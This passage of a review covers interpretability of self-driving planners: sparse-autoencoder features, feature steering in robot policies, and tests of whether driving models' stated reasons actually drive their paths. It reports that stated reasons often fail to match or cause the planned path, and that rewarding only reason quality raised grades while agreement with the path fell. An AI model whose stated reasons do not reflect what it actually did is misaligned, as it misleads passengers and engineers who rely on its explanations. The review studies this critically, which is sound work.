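where z′ is the edited code. Take the scene with a car ahead and a red light, where x was (2.6, 0.8) and the code contained only the car. Switching off the car and running on the rebuilt values gives (0, 0), which erases the light as well. With the formula, x′ is (2.6, 0.8) − (2.6, 0) = (0, 0.8), so the part that the autoencoder missed survives. If the engineer edits nothing, x′ equals x and the planner behaves exactly as before. An edit of this kind on GTRS would allow a direct comparison with the original score of 0.524.

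### A planner with one camera

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues built a planner with a simple structure so they could study its features. It receives the front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and the route intent (left, right or straight on). A single list of 384 values, called the query, starts with only the past motion and the intent. Four transformer blocks then add information from 1,024 patches of the image. The planner turns the finished query into 50 candidate paths of five seconds each, predicts the error of each path and picks the one with the lowest predicted error.

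The planner is simple, but on recordings from Waymo its paths were on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three other planners. Everything the planner takes from the image passes through the query, so the query is a good place for an autoencoder. The autoencoder has 384 features, no more than the number of values in the query, and up to 24 can be active at once. If the query stores more than 384 concepts, the autoencoder must still mix several concepts in some features or leave some concepts out.

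Gagvani and colleagues linked features that tend to be active in the same scenes, which gave four clusters of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. The scenes that most activated these clusters showed slow or stationary cars with a straight route, left turns, fast straight driving, and right turns. The researchers then assigned each scene to its most active cluster, and the cluster matched the route intent in 98.3% of scenes.

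The figure is weak evidence of how the planner represents a road, because the intent is one of the planner's inputs. It enters the query at the start, so finding it there at the end mostly confirms that the autoencoder didn't lose it. The same goes for speed, which the planner receives as part of the past motion. Most scenes were also easy. The match was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. Those numbers imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been correct that often.

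To measure how much the image contributes to the features, Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 images with all three intents and two past motions, one of a stationary car and one of a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
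| Intent combined with past motion | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image combined with intent | 7.2% |
| Image combined with past motion | 6.9% |
| All three combined | 4.4% |

A combined share covers effects that depend on more than one input. For example, a feature that responds to a red light only when the car is moving adds to the combined share for the image and past motion. The image's direct share is 14.3%, and the combinations that include it add another 18.5%, so the image plays some part in about a third of the variation. The rest depends only on intent and past motion.

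This is a little worrying, given how well planners can do on recordings without a camera, but the shares describe the features, not the plan. A feature that comes on only at red lights adds little to the total variation but may still be what stops the car. The past motions chosen, a stationary car and a moving one, also differ more than most pairs of moments in ordinary traffic, which probably makes past motion look more important than it usually is.

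### Edited lights and steered features

Gagvani and colleagues used their scene-editing pipeline to find features that respond to particular objects. The pipeline edited 615 of 1,000 scenes, including 193 where it turned a green light red, 145 where it added a pedestrian, and 46 where it added a stop sign. Past motion and intent stayed the same, so any change in the features came from the edited image.

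In one scene, turning the traffic light red strongly changed a small number of features, and the plan went from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. But another added stop sign barely changed the plan, even though it was clearly visible. In another scene, the image editor also distorted the street and deleted some parked cars when it added the sign, so a change in a feature may have nothing to do with the sign.

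To test what the features do, Gagvani and colleagues raised them one at a time:

zᵢ′ = max(0, zᵢ + αsᵢ).

Here sᵢ reflects how much feature i normally varies, and α sets the strength of the push, up to 2. The planner then generated and scored its paths again from the altered query. Some features had consistent effects. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations, and feature 326 reliably moved the path sideways.

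If a feature makes the planner stop at red lights, turning the light red should increase the feature's activation, and increasing that activation directly should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues compared these two effects for the features that responded most to edits introducing red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The researchers acknowledge that some features respond to the image without a clear corresponding effect on braking.

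They also checked whether a feature's behaviour on ordinary recordings predicts its effect when someone raises it. For sideways movement it did fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69 across features. For the curvature of the path, the correlation was −0.29, and the directions agreed for only 40% of features. An engineer who named a feature after the sharp bends on which it is active would be wrong about its effect on the path more often than not.

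Finally, Gagvani and colleagues trained a small extra network, an adapter, to correct the planner's predicted errors for the 50 paths using the sparse features. This brought the chosen paths 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres, closer to the human driver's. The improvement was 2.74% when the adapter used the query directly, and 2.86% when an untrained encoder replaced the autoencoder and learned along with the adapter. The sparse features therefore account for roughly one centimetre of the improvement. This suggests the sparse form makes some information slightly easier to use, but it is weak evidence about why the planner chooses a path.

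### Closed-loop tests on robot arms

Both driving studies tested their planners on recordings, so neither shows how a car with an edited planner would drive. Researchers have made more progress with robot arms, where a failed attempt does less damage than a car crash.

Jin and colleagues ran edited policies in a simulator and compared their chosen features with random ones, a control missing from the GTRS experiment. In OpenVLA, they chose features whose activity changed at important moments, such as a grasp. Switching off one such feature lowered the success rate by 19 points on average, while switching off a random active feature changed it by less than one point. In the part of π0.5 that produces the movements, switching off chosen features usually cut the success rate to almost zero, while switching off random ones lowered it by 1 to 23 points, depending on the layer.

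Amplifying a random feature can also change behaviour without disrupting the task. When Jin and colleagues did this in π0.5, the robot arm lifted a bowl 6 centimetres higher than usual and still completed the task in all 30 trials. So even if a feature steers a planner smoothly, the selection method may have been wrong to pick it.

### Memorised scenes and names given by people

A feature may also stand for a particular recording instead of a general concept. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many attempts, and memorised if it is specific to one attempt, one scene or a narrow version of a task. They labelled a sample of features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest, using measures such as the share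 of attempts in which a feature is active. The large majority of features were memorised. Fine-tuning on small sets of demonstrations increased memorisation, while larger, more varied sets led to more general features.

The same could easily happen with driving data. NAVSIM includes several moments from the same drive, and sometimes the same place on different dates. A feature that seems to detect yellow markings at left turns might only detect one junction. This risk is one of Motzkus and Bernhard's reasons for keeping the autoencoder small, and one of their quality measures penalises features that reveal which recording a scene came from. But they don't report how many of the final features depend on a single place.

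Names add a further weakness, because a person who looks at the scenes where a feature is most active will usually find something they have in common. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, replace this judgement with a rule. They fix a list of concepts in advance, label every frame automatically, and compute two numbers for each pair of feature and concept:

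precision = (frames where the feature is active and the concept is true) / (frames where the feature is active),

recall = (frames where the feature is active and the concept is true) / (frames where the concept is true).

Suppose a driving feature is active in 100 frames, 95 of which show a red light, and the recordings contain 1,000 frames with a red light. Its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.095. "Red light" is an accurate name for it, but the planner must detect most red lights some other way. A feature gets a name only if its precision and recall both reach a minimum, and it keeps the name only if they do so again on attempts that were not used to choose it.

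Ahmed and colleagues found many features whose names passed this test, whereas none of OpenVLA's single neurons did. They think Swann and colleagues found so much memorisation partly because their method averages all the pieces of a frame together before passing the result to the autoencoder. That may be right, but the concepts on the list mostly describe the robot's own movements and its contact with objects, which a simulator can label automatically. Nobody has a comparable list for everything that matters on a road. Neither driving study tests its feature names on separate recordings.

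A feature's name can pass its test and still mislead someone who wants to use the feature. Ahmed and colleagues held features at a high value while a robot was running. In OpenVLA, the arm moved as the name predicted for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In π0.5, it moved the opposite way. Holding the feature named for movement along one axis at a high value cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. With random features held high instead, the share was 48%. The name correctly described when the feature was active, but an engineer who relied on such a name to make a car brake could make it accelerate.

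## Explanations in words, and whether they match the driving

A passenger can't study an attention map in the middle of a junction, but can understand a sentence such as "the car slows down because the light is red". The sentence is also more specific than a map, because it names an object, its state and the car's response. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) built a system that generates such sentences and ties them to the driving network's attention.

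### Aligning the text with the controller's attention

The system has a controller that drives the car and a text generator that explains the driving. The controller resembles Kim and Canny's attention network, but it takes the latest four frames and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. The generator is a separate LSTM that produces a sentence one word at a time from the video and the controller's outputs.

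Kim and colleagues compared three versions of the generator. With strong alignment, it receives the image features that the controller's own attention has selected. With weak alignment, it computes its own attention map, and training penalises any difference from the controller's map:

L = λ Σₜ Σᵢ αᶜₜ,ᵢ log(αᶜₜ,ᵢ / αʲₜ,ᵢ),

where αᶜ are the controller's attention weights, αʲ are the generator's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the controller puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the car ahead, a traffic light and the kerb. If the generator uses the same weights, the penalty is zero. If it swaps the weights of the car and the kerb, the penalty is 1.17 times λ. Without alignment, the generator has its own map and no penalty.

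Kim and colleagues call the unaligned text a rationalisation, because it justifies the action after the fact, and the aligned text introspective, because it draws on the controller's internal state. In one example, the controller attended to the vehicle in front. The aligned versions produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the unaligned one produced "because it's turning to the right".

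Alignment makes the text and the driving depend on similar parts of the image, but the text may still misreport what the controller used there. The controller might have slowed because of a lane marking beside the car in front, but the generator would still mention the car if people usually do. The text also did not influence the driving, because the researchers trained the controller first and kept it fixed while they trained the generator.

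### Explanations from people who were not driving

The training sentences come from BDD-X, a dataset that Kim and colleagues built from 6,984 dashcam videos, about 77 hours of driving. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched each video and imagined they were driving instructors. They marked when each action began and ended, described it in one box and gave the reason in another. They annotated 26,228 actions, an average of 3.8 per video.

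The annotators were not the drivers, and they could not know what a neural network would respond to. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations are rationalisations and that nobody can write training text that gives the controller's true reasons. If a controller slowed for bushes where stop signs often stand, hardly any sentence in the dataset would train the generator to give that explanation.

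Human judges then rated the text generated for 250 stretches of video. Three judges rated each sentence, which counted as correct if at least two found no error. The last column gives CIDEr-D, an automatic score for similarity to the annotators' wording.

| | Descriptions judged correct | Explanations judged correct | CIDEr-D for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 92.8% | 64.0% | 62.0 |
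| Strong alignment | 90.8% | 62.4% | 66.1 |
| Weak alignment | 93.5% | 66.0% | 69.5 |

Weak alignment scored two percentage points higher than no alignment, a difference of five explanations out of 250, which could easily be chance. Strong alignment scored lower than no alignment. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where a stop sign could be but isn't, and that this confuses the generator. If so, the version tied most closely to the controller scored lower because it reflected what the controller actually attended to.

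The ratings measure plausibility. A judge who approved "because the light is red" confirmed only that the reason suited the video. To test whether the light affected the controller, the researchers could have masked the light and checked whether the acceleration changed. They mention causal filtering, the masking step from Kim and Canny's work, as future work.

### Models that generate a reason before a path

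Many driving models from 2025 and 2026 generate a reason before they generate a path. Researchers call them vision-language-action models because a single system takes in images, produces text and outputs movements. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, generates a short reason, and then plans about six seconds of driving. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on NVIDIA's test hardware, including 70 milliseconds to generate the reason.

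NVIDIA tried to avoid some faults of earlier driving explanations, such as vague advice to be cautious and reasons that refer to events that had not happened yet. Its annotators picked a moment about half a second before the car changed its behaviour, and listed only causes visible in the two seconds before that moment. They then chose the driving decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence connecting it to the causes. People labelled roughly a tenth of the data this way, and a language model labelled the rest.

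Training on these reasons improved the driving. On difficult recordings, the best of six sampled paths was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained on the same recordings without reasons. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases instead of 17%.

The model may drive better without acting on the reasons it states. Learning to name the relevant objects may improve the image features that the path also depends on. Generating the words also gives the network extra steps of computation, which could help whatever the words are. And the part of the model that draws the path receives the internal values for the images and past motion as well as those for the sentence, so it can draw the path without using the sentence.

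Suppose a car approaches a red light where another car has already stopped. The model outputs "stop for the red light" and a path that brakes, but it brakes only because of the stopped car. The sentence will match the path in every recording where cars are waiting at a red light. The mismatch appears only when the light is red and the road ahead is empty, because the model then outputs the same sentence with a path that doesn't brake.

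NVIDIA's results show that a model can give better reasons for its driving while those reasons match its path less well. In the last stage of training, after the model had learned to imitate the labelled reasons, engineers used reinforcement learning with up to three rewards. One came from a large model that graded each reason against a reference, another came from a program that checked whether the path carried out the stated action, and the third was for safety.

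| Rewards | Grade of the reason (0 to 5) | Reason and path agree | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 |
| Reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 |
| Reason and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 |
| Reason, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 |

When training rewarded only the model's stated reasons, their grade rose by almost half, but they agreed less with the path. Someone who read only the reasons would have thought the model much improved. Also rewarding agreement fixed the drop, but a path can agree with a stated reason without depending on it, as in the red-light example.

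### Checking each step of the reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its path, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful.

The researchers compared the path errors of two versions of Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. For 200 scenes, an annotator saw the image and the reason each version gave for its driving, and judged whether the reasons differed and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways error fell most reliably when the annotator preferred the later version's reason, but the path often improved even when the reason stayed the same or got worse. The researchers describe the link between better reasons and better paths as weak and inconclusive. A better path with an unchanged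 reason is also not strong evidence that the reason is unfaithful, because a car can "keep distance to the lead vehicle" well or badly.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a planner whose reasoning has fixed parts: a description of the scene, a justification, and a short statement of the manoeuvre. A second network, the critic, checks five relations:

- the scene and its description
- the description and the justification
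- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

The critic learned from labels generated by Google's Gemini model. On a sample of 100 reasoning traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the relation. The planner's reward was higher when its path error was small and the critic's scores were high. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training on data from the United States.

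| Training | Path error (m) | Whole trace consistent | Justification matches path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for a small path error | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward for a small path error and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

The critic made the traces much more consistent than the path reward alone did, but it increased path error by 15 centimetres. Gemini also graded the final traces, so part of the gain may come from learning Gemini's particular standards. In more than a quarter of scenes, even the best planner produced a justification that didn't match its path.

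Foutter and colleagues also painted hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in the same family. The difference, which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement, is about five scenes against three. The low success rate of all the planners is a more useful result than this difference.

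In a faithful planner, every step must fit the next, so an inconsistency is evidence against faithfulness. But a planner could pass every consistency check and still compute its path without using the text. Ruling that out requires changing the text and seeing what happens to the path.

### Changing the reason or the scene

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, made that change in four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They kept the camera images fixed, replaced the model's reason with an edited one, and let the model plan again. Since any change of wording might disturb the path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

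Δ = d(edited reason) − d(paraphrase),

where d is the average distance between the new path and the one the model planned from its original reason. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the results in metres for the three models they tested on 349 driving events from an NVIDIA dataset.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
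| Delete the reason | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert the decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rewrite the decision so that it is wrong | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was text than on its content. ORION, tested on a different dataset, showed a similar pattern, and rewriting its reason to be wrong moved its path no further than paraphrasing it did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the content, but its largest response was only 19% as large as the effect of blanking the cameras.

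Alpamayo-1.5's path also hardly changed when the reason was missing. A false reason could change the path, but the true one seems to have added little that the planner couldn't get from the images.

Blanking the cameras is a harsh comparison, because it removes the road as well as the objects on it. A small response to a false sentence may also be good, since the car should brake for a visible pedestrian even if the text says the road is clear. But if a planner ignores its own sentence, even safely, that sentence can't be the cause of its path.

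Manalu and colleagues also edited the scene. They found the object that each reason named, such as a stopped truck, erased it from every relevant camera frame along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. This gave 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reasons consistently left out the erased object, so the text depends on the images. But the planned path didn't always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 generated "nudge right" because of a truck. After the truck was erased, it generated "nudge left" because of another vehicle, but planned nearly the same path. They found such cases by inspection and don't report how common they were.

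Finally, they checked unedited outputs in which the reason mentioned moving left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance.

The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the Alpamayo models. The test uses only the path's endpoint, so a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left counts as a move to the left. Measuring sideways movement relative to the lane would be better. AutoVLA's stated direction nearly always matched its path, but changing the stated decision barely moved the path. The text and the path probably both follow the navigation instruction that the model receives.

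The difference between the two Alpamayo models is hard to attribute to training, because Manalu and colleagues treat Alpamayo-R1 as a model without reinforcement learning, whereas the *Alpamayo-R1* paper describes reinforcement learning as part of the model's development.

### Predicting the path from the sentence

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, measured how much a reader could learn from the reason alone. They gave a language model the reasons Alpamayo produced for 1,181 ordinary clips, but no images, and asked it to predict whether the planned path would bring the car to a stop within 6.4 seconds.

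The predictions were right for 84.3% of the clips. Always answering "no stop" would have been right for 75.5%, so the reasons improved accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. The car's plan included a stop in 64% of the clips where the reader predicted one, and in 6% of the clips where it didn't.

Many of the errors were unavoidable because the sentences were so general. The 1,181 clips had only 258 different reasons, and 37% of clips had a reason that also appeared word for word with the opposite outcome. The most common reason, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is directly ahead in our lane", accompanied 245 plans, which ranged from 10 metres (crawling in a queue) to 208 metres (motorway speed).

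A vague explanation can still be true, and the car may really have been keeping its distance in all 245 clips. But the explanation leaves out how hard the car will brake, which a passenger might most want to know. Feng and colleagues also found that altered camera images can change the planned path without changing the explanation, and they conclude that a safety monitor has to check the path itself.

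### Where the three studies agree

All three studies found that the stated reason carries some information about the path but doesn't determine it. They disagree about how close the connection is, mainly because they measured different things. Foutter and colleagues measured whether the text and the path fit together, Manalu and colleagues tested whether changing the text changes the path, and Feng and colleagues tested whether the text predicts the path. AutoVLA shows that a model's text can fit its path well even when changing the text has little effect on the path.

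Alpamayo's stated reasons predicted stopping fairly well but sideways direction hardly at all. This difference is plausible because stopping is a large, unmistakable event, while many of the sideways movements were probably small adjustments within a lane. An engineer might reasonably give some weight to "stop for the pedestrian" from such a model but very little to "nudge left".

Nobody has yet tested the planner trained with the consistency critic by swapping its stated manoeuvre for another. If that training made the planner more faithful, the swap should move its path further than the same swap does in a planner trained only for accuracy. If the path did not change, the training would have taught the planner to describe its paths better without making it use the descriptions to choose them.

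### What explanations do for people

The people in these studies only judged or labelled text, so their ratings can't show whether explanations help passengers anticipate what a car will do or help engineers find faults.

Omeiza and colleagues explain why it matters to measure whether explanations match the driving separately from whether people trust the car. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the car can actually do. People who trust a car too little won't use it even if it would serve them well, and people who trust it too much rely on it in situations it can't handle. The survey cites studies in which explanations influenced trust, but an increase is good only if the car's abilities justify it.

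The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a human evaluation in which people found explanations based on objects more persuasive than those based on pixels. Adding text also increased trust among users and manufacturers. Both findings concern people's attitudes. In the models above, the stated reasons match the paths only loosely, so a fluent explanation could raise trust just when the path is about to differ from what it says.

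The *OCTET* user study comes closer to measuring understanding, because it examined how well people could anticipate a network's failures. But the participants saw edited street scenes, so the result may not apply to attention maps or spoken reasons.

The stopping test that Feng and colleagues gave to a language model would also work well with passengers. Each person would watch a clip that ends just before the car acts and predict whether it will stop. Some would see only the video, some would also get the attention map or the car's stated reason, and some would get a reason borrowed from a clip with the opposite outcome. An explanation is useful if it makes predictions more accurate than the video alone does. If the borrowed reasons raise reported trust as much as the real ones, the added trust comes from being given any explanation, regardless of its content. A similar test for engineers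 would train a network with a known fault, such as braking for a dashboard light, and compare how often engineers find the fault with and without each kind of explanation.
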